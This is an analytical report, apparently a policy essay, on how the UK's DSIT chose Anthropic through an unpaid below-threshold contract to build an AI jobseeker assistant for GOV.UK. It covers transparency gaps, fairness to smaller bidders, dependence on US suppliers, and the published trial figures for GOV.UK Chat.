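Much therefore depended on the contract's estimated value of £0. Under *Guidance: Valuation of Contracts* (2026), a department estimates the most it could pay, including during any extension, and it is unlawful to choose a low figure to avoid the rules. For unpaid work, that maximum is £0. But the department must also count anything it supplies to the contractor free of charge under the contract, such as equipment. If GDS supplied anything like this, the true value was above zero. The general calculation leaves out any better reputation or later contract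 the supplier hopes to gain, so the figure is a poor measure of what the work was worth to Anthropic.

An unpaid contract may not fall under these rules, because the Act defines a below-threshold contract as one "for pecuniary interest". DSIT deserves credit for treating the pilot as a procurement anyway, since the government had described its unpaid partnership with Google Cloud, a month earlier, as outside the Act.

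DSIT was not necessarily avoiding scrutiny. Clifford's Action Plan had asked for "fast light-touch procurement" to get pilots started. In the commentary *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Sanchez-Graells expected the plan to affect procurement mainly at the Pilot and Scale stages. An unpaid trial below the threshold is about the lightest form of procurement, but it also meant that almost none of the Act's disclosure rules applied to a project that techUK called the government's most ambitious use of AI so far.

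### What remains unpublished

In March 2026 DSIT's page for the whole procurement, also titled *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), still listed only the March and August notices. There is no public award notice. DSIT has not disclosed how many companies bid, who they were, how it scored them, or when it signed an agreement with Anthropic. The agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot check whether the final terms matched the unpaid year that techUK described. DSIT had asked for "suitable organisations" in the plural, so it is also unclear whether Anthropic was the only winner.

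Work on the assistant had begun by 16 March 2026, when Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told an MP that GDS was running the pilot and that it would finish soon.

Official sources differ on whether DSIT should have published more. According to *Notice types and sequences*, a help page on Find Tender, the government's website for public contracts, departments must publish a contract details notice for every below-threshold contract. The Cabinet Office's guidance, which follows the Act more closely, sets a minimum of £12,000 for central government. In another answer that day, Murray gave the same figure for the contracts that departments publish. If that minimum applies, DSIT broke no rule by not publishing a contract details notice for a £0 contract. It had no duty to publish a tender notice either, but it did.

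DSIT has been more open about much smaller decisions than about the choice of Anthropic to build the GOV.UK assistant. In October 2025 it bought a year's access to various AI models from the American company OpenRouter, without a competition, for £130,000 including VAT. Two weeks after signing, it published the supplier's name, the price and the date in *API Access OpenRouter* (2025). It had to publish these details because the contract was worth more than £12,000.

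The gap extends beyond DSIT. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs in October 2025 that some parts of government were publishing fewer notices than before the Act. He suggested that authorities might not be complying, or might be choosing not to publish voluntary notices for below-threshold tenders.

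### Whether the memorandum led to the selection

Because the scores and bidders are unknown, DSIT's choice of Anthropic has three possible explanations. The memorandum may have led to the selection, it may only have given the company a head start, or it may have mattered little because Anthropic won an open competition.

Much of the evidence that the memorandum led to the selection comes from Anthropic. When DSIT chose the company, Anthropic wrote that the two sides had been collaborating since the signing on how to bring AI into government services. It called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes of that work". In the trade press, AI News' *Anthropic selected to build government AI assistant pilot* (2026) also links the two, describing DSIT as "operationalising" the memorandum, as though the tender had been a step in carrying it out.

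A minister, Narayan, made the same connection more loosely in the March 2026 answer that named no measurable deliverables. Narayan gave the GOV.UK assistant as an example of the work already under way with the companies that had signed memorandums. The assistant also fits the memorandum's first practical aim, which was to help people use government services online.

But a newly selected supplier has good reason to describe its relationship with the customer as a continuous success, and Narayan was answering a question about the memorandums, so naturally looked for results to credit to them. Events before the signing are better evidence. A month earlier, the government had already promised to expand an AI tool for citizens by the summer, and GDS was building GOV.UK Chat with OpenAI's technology. DSIT would probably have wanted an agentic assistant even without the memorandum.

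The choice of supplier is harder to trace to the memorandum. DSIT did not require bidders to have one, and the signed text contained no promise to Anthropic about later procurements. By the time bids opened, the UK government had similar agreements with NVIDIA, Cohere and OpenAI, so a memorandum alone would not have been enough to secure the work. The memorandum is part of the project's history, but the records do not show that it decided who would build the assistant.

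### Whether Anthropic had a head start

The best evidence that Anthropic had a head start is DSIT's description of the Scan phase. By 25 March 2025, DSIT had signed only one of its AI memorandums, the one with Anthropic, and that memorandum's clause on public services closely matches DSIT's stated purpose for the Scan phase. Anthropic was almost certainly one of the vendors.

A company in that position could learn what officials wanted, what data they could offer and how GOV.UK's systems worked, while its competitors could attend a half-hour webinar. Once DSIT had restricted the early tenders to companies with their own models, a vendor was well placed if it had already shown officials its model.

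Under the Procurement Act, a department that talks to suppliers before awarding a public contract must take steps to stop any of them gaining an unfair advantage, and must exclude a supplier if it cannot remove that advantage. The Act defines a public contract as one above the threshold, so the £0 valuation removed the protection that mattered most to Anthropic's rivals, along with the duty to publish the result.

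In the tender record for the planning tool, DSIT stated that its early conversations with suppliers had been high-level, that it had told them nothing it would not tell every bidder, and that nobody had gained an unfair advantage. Its two notices for the GOV.UK assistant contain no such statement about the Scan partnerships, though one could have reassured rivals.

The advantage may have been modest, or at least not Anthropic's alone. DSIT wrote of "vendors", so at least one other company took part. OpenAI knew GDS well from the earlier versions of GOV.UK Chat, and may have understood the website's problems better than Anthropic did in early 2025. Companies that first heard of the project in March had nearly five months to prepare before the tender opened. They then had 25 days to bid, the normal minimum for a larger contract when companies bid electronically and get all the documents at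 the start.

Anthropic may also have gained more from GOV.UK Chat than from the memorandum. A written answer by Baroness Lloyd of Effra, published in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), shows that GDS was evaluating Claude for that tool by 30 October 2025. Bids for the assistant had closed seven weeks earlier, and DSIT had not yet announced a winner. If GDS staff were testing Claude on government guidance while they or their colleagues were judging the bids, they knew one bidder's product unusually well. Baroness Lloyd said that GDS chose models for their performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards, and did not mention the memorandum.

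Anthropic therefore likely began with some advantage, and the memorandum probably contributed to it. It is unclear whether the memorandum changed the result. A record of the Scan meetings would help to answer that, as would the questions bidders put to DSIT before the 4 September deadline and the answers they received.

### Whether an open competition decided

The remaining account is that Anthropic simply submitted the best bid. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*, a report for the trade publication IT Brief, wrote that the company had "won a UK government selection process". There is a good argument for this account. Because the pilot was below the threshold, DSIT could have awarded it directly to Anthropic, as it awarded the OpenRouter contract directly to OpenRouter. An official who had already chosen Anthropic would have had no legal need to publish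 a tender and invite OpenAI or Google to compete.

An open competition can still have only one entrant, though. DSIT asked for a company that could build an advanced agentic system, preferably on its own model, and work on it for a year without pay. Perhaps a dozen companies in the world could do that, and not all of them would want to. The memorandum probably had little influence if three or four strong bidders took part. If Anthropic was the only bidder, the open procedure had very little effect on the choice, and the reasons other companies didn't bid matter more than the scoring.

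Tarre's wording adds little to the evidence, because the article gives no account of the contest and relies on Anthropic's description of the project. The notice also contains little about the scoring, because DSIT left the breakdown of its technical criteria to the tender pack. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether, for example, bidders earned marks for knowing GOV.UK's systems, which would have given a bidder with a head start a direct scoring advantage. For the planning tool, by contrast, DSIT published the main weightings while the contest was still open.

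The records show that a public tender came between the memorandum and Anthropic's selection, so the memorandum did not lead directly to the selection. They do not show whether Anthropic won a close contest on merit or faced so little competition that its early access was enough. DSIT could make this much clearer by publishing the number of valid bids, which would not reveal any company's secrets.

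### The objection to unpaid work

Critics of free pilots argue that they favour rich companies and help those companies win paid contracts later. techUK acknowledged the first point when it wrote that the pro bono terms were "limiting participation". A company that works unpaid for a year has to cover its salaries and computing bills from other income or investors' money, which is manageable for a large AI developer but could ruin a start-up.

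For contracts below the threshold, a department generally may not screen out bidders at the start by checking their finances or experience, because such checks are a particular burden on small firms. DSIT's offer of no pay would have much the same effect as a financial check, which puts it in tension with these rules.

Davies told the committee that small firms' share of central government's procurement spending had already fallen from 12% to 7% between 2018 and 2023, while their share of local government's spending had risen. The paid work around the assistant was supposed to compensate them, but the Mthree contract is a poor example. DSIT recorded in the award notice that Mthree is not a small or medium-sized company, and DSIT bought through a framework that new suppliers could not join just for this contract.

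Davies told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that government often fails to understand the long-term dependence a single purchase can create. The evidence was about government technology in general, but it also applies to later contracts for the assistant. If GDS spends a year writing instructions for Claude, building tests around its typical mistakes and training staff to work with it, Anthropic will have a working product to demonstrate when DSIT buys the national service. A rival would have only a proposal and would have to persuade GDS to redo much of that work. Anthropic could therefore win without anyone acting improperly, and its early unpaid work would have helped it win a later contract, as critics say Palantir's £1 contract did.

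The unpaid pilot has advantages for the government. If the assistant proves useless, DSIT has lost staff time and some engineering costs, but it owes Anthropic nothing. The law also makes a later paid deal harder to hide than the pilot was. A new contract above the threshold would normally need a competition and an award notice. If DSIT instead started paying Anthropic under the existing agreement, the full rules would apply once the total passed the threshold, and DSIT would have to publish a notice before making the change.

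Still, DSIT had a fairer approach available in its planning tender, which asked for two unpaid weeks, not a year, and promised the winner a paid contract whose later phases DSIT could cancel. Bidders also had to price each phase, including support after launch. For GOV.UK Companion, DSIT listed only technical criteria, so unless the tender pack asked for future prices, DSIT learned nothing from the competition about what a national assistant would cost. It will need that information more than any other if it reaches the Scale stage with one experienced supplier.

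In March 2026, an MP asked how DSIT was ensuring that British AI firms had equitable access to procurement. Narayan replied that the government's AI Commercial Strategy gives government teams a clear model for buying AI, lets them choose the best route for each need, and uses methods that encourage experimentation and support British start-ups and smaller firms. DSIT's procurement policy also sets a target of 40% for small and medium-sized firms across the department and its agencies by 2027-28. In its *Small and medium-sized enterprise (SME) action plan 2025 to 2028*, DSIT promised simpler procurement templates and an online marketplace to connect public bodies with innovative companies.

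These measures may well help small firms to win other government work, but they do not address the complaint that DSIT asked for a year of free labour on GOV.UK Companion, a project that could lead to a national contract. Shorter forms do not help a firm that can't afford to work unpaid. The measure that comes closest to addressing this complaint is a scheme worth up to £100 million for buying research and development from British AI companies, which the government's Sovereign AI unit announced in *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). The scheme offers money as well as less paperwork, but it opened in August 2026, a year after DSIT invited bids for the assistant.

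## What was announced in January 2026, and how Anthropic's engineers work with government staff

DSIT and Anthropic both announced the jobseeker assistant on 27 January 2026. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* is mainly about a fellowship scheme for British researchers and covers the assistant in a few sentences and a quotation. Anthropic gave the assistant its own page, which is the source of most public information about the design and the working arrangement.

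### The two announcements compared

| Point | UK government release | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "A new partnership"; no mention of the memorandum | Builds on the memorandum and is one of its first major outcomes |
| Product | An assistant "for public services"; does not name GOV.UK or Claude | An assistant for GOV.UK that runs on Claude |
| First users | Jobseekers | People entering or re-entering work |
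| Functions | Custom career advice and help with finding a job | Career advice, training, explanations of support, routing to services, memory |
| Choice and data | "Entirely optional"; nothing on data | Users control what it remembers and can opt out at any time |
| Timing | Pilot to begin "later this year" | No date |
| Staff | Nothing on Anthropic's engineers | Engineers work beside GDS staff |
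| Payment | Nothing | Nothing |

The most noticeable difference is that DSIT didn't mention the memorandum. Both texts carry the same quotation from Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK, Ireland and Northern Europe, so the two press offices had evidently been in touch, and DSIT probably knew that Anthropic would present the assistant as a result of the memorandum. DSIT may have left the memorandum out because its release was mostly about something else. But it also had a motive to do so, because if a minister had credited the assistant to an agreement signed six months before the tender opened, rival bidders might have asked what the tender was for. Neither side mentioned the tender, though Anthropic wrote that DSIT had "selected" it.

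DSIT and Anthropic also offered users different protections. DSIT repeated its August 2025 promise that the assistant would be "entirely optional", meaning that nobody has to start using it, while Anthropic offered an opt-out for people who have started and want to stop. DSIT's promise matters to people on unemployment benefits, who usually have to show that they are looking for work, because a jobcentre could otherwise require them to use the assistant. DSIT did not explain whether a jobcentre adviser could still press someone to use it.

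### What the assistant is meant to do

An invented example shows how the announced functions would work together. Martin, 51, gave up his job as an accounts clerk four years ago to care for his father, who has since died. He opens the GOV.UK app and types that he wants office work again but that his software skills are out of date. The assistant asks what he used to do, how many hours he wants and how far he can travel. It suggests payroll and purchasing jobs as well as accounts clerk jobs, and finds an evening course in bookkeeping software at a nearby college. Martin asks whether he can claim any benefits in the meantime. The assistant explains how savings affect Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and sends him to the service where he can apply.

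Two weeks later Martin has a place on the course and comes back to ask about vacancies. The assistant remembers the course and his travel limit, so he does not have to explain them again. He notices that it has also stored his remark about depression, and he deletes it. In the spring he finds a job and opts out altogether.

Judging by the announcements, Martin would still have to fill in his own benefit claim. DSIT had been more ambitious in the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, a press release issued just before the tender. It described AI agents that filled in forms, completed applications and booked appointments, including one that would register someone who had moved home with a new GP and update the address on their driving licence. Five months later, DSIT and Anthropic were describing advice and guidance. They may have narrowed the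 product, or they may have decided to start with its safer functions. The second would fit DSIT's promise to build the project in small stages.

It is also unclear whether the assistant would learn about Martin's circumstances from what he typed or from records the government already holds, such as his past earnings. GOV.UK Chat has no access to such records. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. An assistant with that access could tell Martin roughly what he would receive, but a fault or security breach would expose much more about him.

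If Martin deletes the remark about depression from the assistant's memory, a copy may remain in its developers' logs. GOV.UK Chat avoids much of this problem by rejecting personal details. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published in October 2025, the tool rejects any question containing what looks like a phone number, email address or bank card number. GDS stores the questions and answers for 12 months, and its staff use them to check quality. An assistant with a memory has to accept personal details, and its developers will want similar logs to find out when it gives bad advice. Anthropic promised users "full control over their data", which suggests that Martin should be able to delete the logged copy too, but neither Anthropic nor the government has explained how this would work.

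The Government Digital Service's privacy notice *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) lists DSIT as the chatbot's data controller, the body that decides how and why to process personal data. DSIT does not appear to have published a privacy notice for the jobseeker assistant, which will probably collect far more sensitive information.

### How the two teams work together

In August 2025, before it had a partner, DSIT asked AI companies to "dedicate AI specialists" who would build a prototype over six to twelve months. The specialists would form a "hybrid team" with government experts, and the government would keep ownership of the product.

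In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that its engineers would work alongside civil servants and software developers at GDS "throughout the engagement". The goal was for the government to maintain the system independently. White went further, saying that civil servants should be able to "independently maintain and evolve the system" (HTN, *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant to help people navigate GOV.UK*, 2026). That promise is harder to keep because a team can often keep a service running without understanding it well enough to change it.

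Neither side has published how many engineers Anthropic supplied, how long they would stay or on what terms. The only public indications of how long are in the August release, which gives six to twelve months, and the tender, which planned for a year with a possible six-month extension. If DSIT kept to the tender's pro bono terms, Anthropic pays the engineers. It is not known who directs their daily work, whether they can read users' conversations, or whether the government owns the code they write. DSIT's promise about ownership suggests that the government does own it, but only the unpublished agreement could confirm this.

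In its January release, DSIT was much more open about the fellows than about Anthropic's engineers. It named five fellows and their employers. It also disclosed that Meta was paying $1 million, that the Alan Turing Institute would run the scheme, and that the fellows would spend a year developing open-source tools. DSIT could have published most of the same facts about Anthropic's engineers without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

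Ministers have given different accounts of who is building the assistant. In March 2026 Murray attributed the pilot to GDS, but two days later Narayan wrote that "Anthropic are developing an AI assistant". Both could be true of a mixed team, but how the work is divided affects what the civil servants learn. According to techUK, the winner of the tender would concentrate on "advanced AI reasoning and integration". Integration means connecting the assistant to other systems, which GDS would need to understand particularly well once Anthropic's engineers had left.

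The two organisations had already worked together on GOV.UK Chat. In its transparency record, DSIT wrote that Anthropic had discussed the team's approach, offered suggestions and provided engineering support. It listed the procurement route as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" but did not explain the term. Later that month, in the answer that Parallel Parliament published, Baroness Lloyd said that a team of civil servants was developing the tool "entirely within" GDS. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic's staff advised and civil servants wrote the code.

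DSIT published the record less than four weeks after bids for the jobseeker assistant closed, so GDS staff had probably worked with Anthropic's engineers, as well as Claude, before officials finished judging the bids.

### What the government could maintain alone

DSIT has not published a technical description of the jobseeker assistant. GOV.UK Chat is the best available guide to its design, because GDS runs both projects, both use Claude, and DSIT wanted the assistant to work inside the same GOV.UK app.

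The interface is the easiest part for the government to own. A GDS team makes the app for iPhone and Android, and the app would keep working if Anthropic left.

The connections to other services are more demanding. GOV.UK Chat needs only a simple one, in which GOV.UK's publishing system sends a copy of each new or updated page to a search index, where the tool looks up relevant passages. The jobseeker assistant also needs reliable information about courses and local support. If it ever acts for people, it will need links into the systems of several departments. The government owns those systems and could own the code that connects them. Departments change their services at different times, so that code will need regular repair, but GDS could do this itself if its staff had helped to write the code.

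GDS also writes the model's instructions, mainly in the system prompt, a standing text that tells the model how to behave. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how staff revised this text so that the model would use only GOV.UK guidance and cite the pages it relied on. Staff also built a question router, in which the model classifies each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and then picks a type of response from a fixed list. All of this belongs to the government, but some of its value depends on Claude, because developers adjust instructions to suit a particular model and another model may follow them less well.

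GOV.UK Chat has one set of safety checks that blocks unsuitable questions before the model writes an answer, and another that examines the answer before the user sees it. GDS designed both, but DSIT recorded that a language model helps to judge the answers, and Claude is the only language model in the record. If GDS replaced Claude, it would therefore have to retest the safety checks as well as the answers.

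The test sets matter most for the government's independence from Anthropic. For GOV.UK Chat, GDS staff wrote sample questions with an ideal answer to each, and sample messages with the correct category. They can run the same tests on a rival model to find out what would get worse. The jobseeker assistant needs harder tests, because its conversations may last for weeks and good advice depends on the person. One test question might be whether Martin should have taken the bookkeeping course or applied for jobs straight away. If Anthropic's engineers write those tests, they will be evaluating their own company's model, so civil servants should at least decide which answers count as right.

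The government rents the model. In October 2025 GOV.UK Chat was using Claude Sonnet 4 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. GDS has a private instance, which restricts who can see the data, but GDS does not train or alter the model and has no copy to run elsewhere. It can work around faults in Claude but cannot fix them. Amazon also rents GDS its servers and the Titan model that makes GOV.UK pages searchable. GDS uses a Google product to analyse users' questions.

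Anthropic's aim is therefore realistic if "independently" means without Anthropic's engineers. The government could run the assistant without them and improve most of it. It would still need Claude or a replacement, which it would have to rent unless it used an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

### The argument over dependence on a foreign supplier

Critics raised this problem before DSIT named a partner for the jobseeker assistant. In *UK government's flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust*, a comment piece for MLex, Hersey (2025) described GOV.UK Chat as "based entirely on US tech, and hosted in Ireland". The government had presented its agreement with Anthropic as part of its work on AI sovereignty, meaning national control over important AI technology. Hersey thought the chatbot cast doubt on that ambition.

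Hersey was largely right about the technology. The models, servers and analysis software all come from American companies, and the models run in Amazon's Irish region, according to DSIT's record. Amazon may also process some questions elsewhere in the EU, because GDS uses a "cross-regional" version of the service. "Entirely" goes too far, since civil servants wrote the software that joins these parts together. The deal with Anthropic could at most explain the chatbot's switch to Claude. Hersey wrote that the deal appeared to have led to the chatbot itself, but GDS already had a prototype by July 2023, 19 months before Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum.

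The nationality of the suppliers is a more serious concern than Ireland. Irish data protection law is close to British law, but the US Cloud Act allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. In *CO to Kinishka Narayan Technology Sovereignty*, Onwurah asked the minister whether the government had discussed the Act with Microsoft, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. GOV.UK Chat probably holds little that a foreign investigator would want, because it rejects obvious personal details. A record of what jobseekers said about their health, debts and families would be more sensitive.

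A foreign government could also cut off access to the models. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported in June that the US government had ordered access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended. Key (2026) asked in the New Statesman article *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* whether the country was ready to lose access to the latest technology. The order did not name Claude Sonnet 4, the older model in DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat, so a service running on that model could have continued. But it gave critics a real example of the US government withdrawing Anthropic's models. If that happened to the jobseeker assistant, people could still read the guidance on GOV.UK, but someone in Martin's position might lose a plan that the assistant had been helping him follow for weeks.

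Narayan notes that all the AI companies with 2025 memorandums, including Anthropic, have "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". That presence may help with recruitment and investment, but it does little to reduce dependence, since Anthropic already had a London office when the US government issued its order.

Mike Bracken, who founded GDS and led the creation of GOV.UK, made a broader version of the argument in September 2026. In *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, a report for City AM, Koopman (2026) quoted his view that institutions lose sovereignty "one reasonable decision at a time". Bracken was talking about organisations in general, but the description fits this project well. DSIT accepted free help for an uncertain pilot, and GDS chose an accurate model for GOV.UK Chat and ran it through Amazon. Each decision is easy to defend,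 but together they could leave a national service relying on a model that the government does not control.

Much of this dependence predates the agreement with Anthropic. Nearly every British public body relies on large American cloud companies, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). GDS would still depend on an American company if it used a British model that ran on Amazon's servers.

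The Government Digital Service (GDS) has already changed supplier once, when it moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's models to Claude, and it wrote that it had built the system so that it could upgrade to new models. But moving to a newer version of Claude is easier than moving to another company's model, and GDS made the switch from OpenAI while the tool was still in testing. It has not published how long the switch took or how much it had to rewrite. The jobseeker assistant would probably be harder to move, because it has to remember people and carry a task through several steps. Being able to switch between OpenAI and Anthropic protects the government if one of them raises its prices or performs badly, but gives it little protection against American export controls, because both companies are American.

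GDS also keeps its choice of model "under regular review", according to Sam Dub, the lead product manager. When a reader of the GDS blog asked why GDS had not hosted an open model itself, he replied that the team had tested some and had chosen the model that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. Prioritising accuracy is reasonable, because a wrong answer about a benefit can cost someone money this week, while the US government may never cut off the model behind GOV.UK Chat. But an open model would deal with the cut-off risk more directly, because nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that the UK government already has.

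Whether the reviews reduce dependence depends on what GDS measures. The criteria that Baroness Lloyd listed in answer to a question in Parliament do not include reliance on a foreign supplier, unless GDS counts it under security. If American models are the most accurate and GDS gives no weight to foreign control, it will keep choosing them. The question also asked about British AI developers, and she replied that the government remained open to working with them but named none.

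The government's other reply is that the skills stay in-house. Civil servants built GOV.UK Chat and know how to test it, and other parts of government also have capable AI engineers. In November 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) announced that engineers from central government would build AI tools to guide young people into jobs, apprenticeships and training. In March 2025 DSIT had planned something very similar for the GOV.UK pilot. The government evidently trusts its own engineers with this kind of product, though they may not have learned any of these skills from Anthropic. Their skills would make Claude easier to replace, but GDS would still need another model that was good enough.

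Ministers also have a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty, which experts quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* saw as a move from abstract policy towards practical questions of national control. The plan may eventually give GDS more British options. In the meantime, GDS could run the jobseeker assistant's test sets on an open model at every review and publish the difference in accuracy. This would show ministers whether they had a usable fallback and, if not, how much worse the service would become without Claude, so they could decide whether to accept that risk before offering the assistant nationwide.

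## What the trials of GOV.UK's AI assistants have shown

GDS has tested two AI tools with the public. It has published figures for GOV.UK Chat from two pilots and the first weeks of a public launch, but does not appear to have published any for the jobseeker assistant, which DSIT chose Anthropic to build. The two are easy to confuse because GDS runs both and both use Claude, but GOV.UK Chat's results don't show how well the jobseeker assistant works.

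### How GOV.UK Chat moved from OpenAI's models to Claude

GDS began with three rounds of internal tests, including an exercise in which colleagues from across government tried to make the system produce unwanted responses. It then let a dozen users try the system before inviting 1,000 people to a private pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

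GDS was evaluating Claude by October 2025, but it has not said publicly when it switched from OpenAI's models or which model it used in each of its two large pilots. The web pilot probably used OpenAI's models, since it began in 2024, and the app pilot probably used Claude, since it took place in 2025.

Ministers explained the change only in general terms. Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords criteria such as performance and cost, which would apply to almost any software purchase, and did not say on which of them Claude had done better. A peer also asked that day how, before choosing Anthropic, the government had assessed the company's use of copyrighted works to train Claude. Baroness Lloyd agreed that the ethical and legal questions were important, then repeated the criteria without describing any assessment.

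### The two pilots

Together, the pilots had more than 10,000 users and received about 26,500 questions. The Government Digital Service called the pilots the government's biggest public test of generative AI so far.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670, over four weeks |
| Questions per user | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Quality review | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
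| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 timed usability tests, 15 week-long diaries, 4,764 user journeys | Speed study with 144 people, observation of 12 people |

In the usability tests, each participant worked through five timed tasks. The diarists spent a week recording how they used the tool, and researchers carried out 30 hours of interviews and observation. The app pilot was narrower because GDS was mainly checking what it had changed since the web pilot. GDS recruited participants through Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so they all had an Apple device and were willing to try experimental software.

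GDS reported that accuracy had risen from 76%, its earliest measurement, to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met every standard that GDS applies to published guidance. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question.

GDS credited the improvement to both its own data scientists and better models, but did not separate the two, so the figures can't show that Claude is more accurate than the OpenAI models it replaced. GDS also wrote that GOV.UK Chat beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but did not name those assistants or give their scores.

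Besides accuracy, users care about whether GOV.UK Chat answers at all. In the web pilot, it gave no answer to some questions that it could have answered if users had phrased them differently. GDS then let it ask a clarifying question when the meaning was unclear, and its answer rate for questions covered by government guidance reached 88%.

If 100 people each ask GOV.UK Chat an in-scope question, it answers 88 of them. The 90% accuracy figure can hardly apply to all 100 questions, since 88 answers cannot include 90 accurate ones. If it applies to the answers given, about 79 people get an accurate answer, nine get one that is wrong or incomplete, and 12 get none. The nine are more worrying than the 12, because someone who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, while someone who reads an incomplete answer about a benefit may act on it. This is why GDS puts a link to the source guidance under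 every answer.

An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS found that users would accept this wait, but the 144 people in its speed study were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers. GDS could show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but this conflicts with the safety checks, which run on finished answers. GDS expects the redesign to take substantial work.

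### How much weight the figures can bear

Users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" GOV.UK Chat, meaning to trick it into giving a harmful or inappropriate response, and GDS reported that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is good evidence that the safeguards can withstand casual misuse. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of *n* attempts succeeds, the true success rate is unlikely to be above 3/*n*, which here is about 0.6%. That estimate applies only if later attackers resemble the people in the pilots, and a determined attacker will try harder than a curious member of the public. GDS has also not explained how it counted the attempts. If it relied on the safeguards to flag them, the count would leave out any successful attempt that the safeguards missed.

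The evidence on satisfaction is much weaker. GDS reported that 73% of app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These percentages appear to come from the 45 survey responses in the app pilot, since GDS attributes them to a follow-up survey of app users and lists only one survey for that pilot. They are also consistent with 45 responses, since 33 out of 45 rounds to 73% and 29 out of 45 rounds to 64%.

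The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* from a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.73 and *n* = 45, this is about 13 percentage points, so the share of users who found the tool useful could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The margin for satisfaction is 14 points, giving a range of 50% to 78%.

The formula also requires a random sample, which the 45 respondents almost certainly were not. They were 7% of the 641 users, and people who fill in a survey often feel more strongly than those who don't. The web pilot's survey received 576 responses, enough for a margin of about four points, but GDS did not include satisfaction figures from it in its summary of the two pilots.

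The 90% accuracy figure has a firmer basis. If it comes from the review of 1,338 in-scope questions, it is based on roughly 1,180 answers and has a margin of error of less than two percentage points. It is still uncertain how well the markers judged those answers, and GDS has not reported how often the experts and the automated tools disagreed.

### The launch in the GOV.UK app

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and announced it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS wrote that the tool performed as well as it had in the latest pilot, but gave no new scores. AISI helped test the tool's safety before the release.

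The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) in Civil Service World, so between 1% and 2% of them had tried the tool. That share is unsurprising for a feature nobody had advertised, but the number of users is far below the "millions" in the title of the government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. The release also cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of the questions people ring call centres about. This is an estimate, and the government has not reported any fall in calls.

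The Government Digital Service (GDS) was more cautious, and its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still described the tool as experimental. The designers had cut the introduction to three screens, covering what the tool is for, the risk of mistakes and the use of conversation data. Some users had told them the tool felt more capable than they expected from a government chatbot, so the designers took care not to overstate what it could do.

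### The jobseeker pilot

In January 2026 DSIT announced that the jobseeker pilot would begin "later this year". Seven weeks later, on 16 March, Murray told Parliament that GDS was already running the pilot and that it would be "concluding soon".

Both statements can be true if GDS began in February or early March and planned only a few weeks of testing, as it had for GOV.UK Chat in the app. It could have moved quickly because, under the tender, work was due to start the previous October. Another possibility is that DSIT was thinking in January of a larger public trial, while Murray was describing a small study that came before it.

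The MP had asked how the pilot affected user satisfaction, call centre volumes and the accuracy of information. Murray replied that the pilot was meant to show whether the technology could help people through complex life events, and that GDS would consider accuracy and value in its "final reporting". He did not commit GDS to measuring call volumes, and he called the assistant a "concept", which suggests it was still some way from being a finished service.

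GDS evidently finished the pilot. By late November 2026, it had written on *GOV.UK app*, a page of the government's digital roadmap, that "our first pilot helped understand" how an AI assistant could help people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and take a next step, such as applying for a job or an apprenticeship. The page doesn't name Anthropic, but this is very probably the pilot Murray described, because the organisation, subject and date (March 2026 onwards) all match.

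If it is, GDS tested the assistant on a much younger group than the tender and Anthropic's announcement implied. A group aged 16 to 24 includes many people looking for a first job and very few returning to work after redundancy or years of caring for a relative. GDS would therefore have learned little about older jobseekers, whose questions about benefits, savings and retraining are often harder.

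The only published user reaction that may relate to this work comes from a test by AI Studio, a government team that builds prototypes for GOV.UK. *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys*, an undated post by Rodger, describes an agentic careers tool that the team had just tested with 16- to 24-year-olds. The tool first asks about a person's goals and constraints. It then searches careers data from the National Careers Service, the King's Trust (a youth charity) and O*NET (an American database of occupations), and writes job suggestions and a step-by-step plan. One participant said it felt "completely personalised to me". Rodger called the first signals "very positive" but gave no scores or number of participants, and did not mention Anthropic or Claude. The prototype could be an early version of the jobseeker assistant or a separate experiment.

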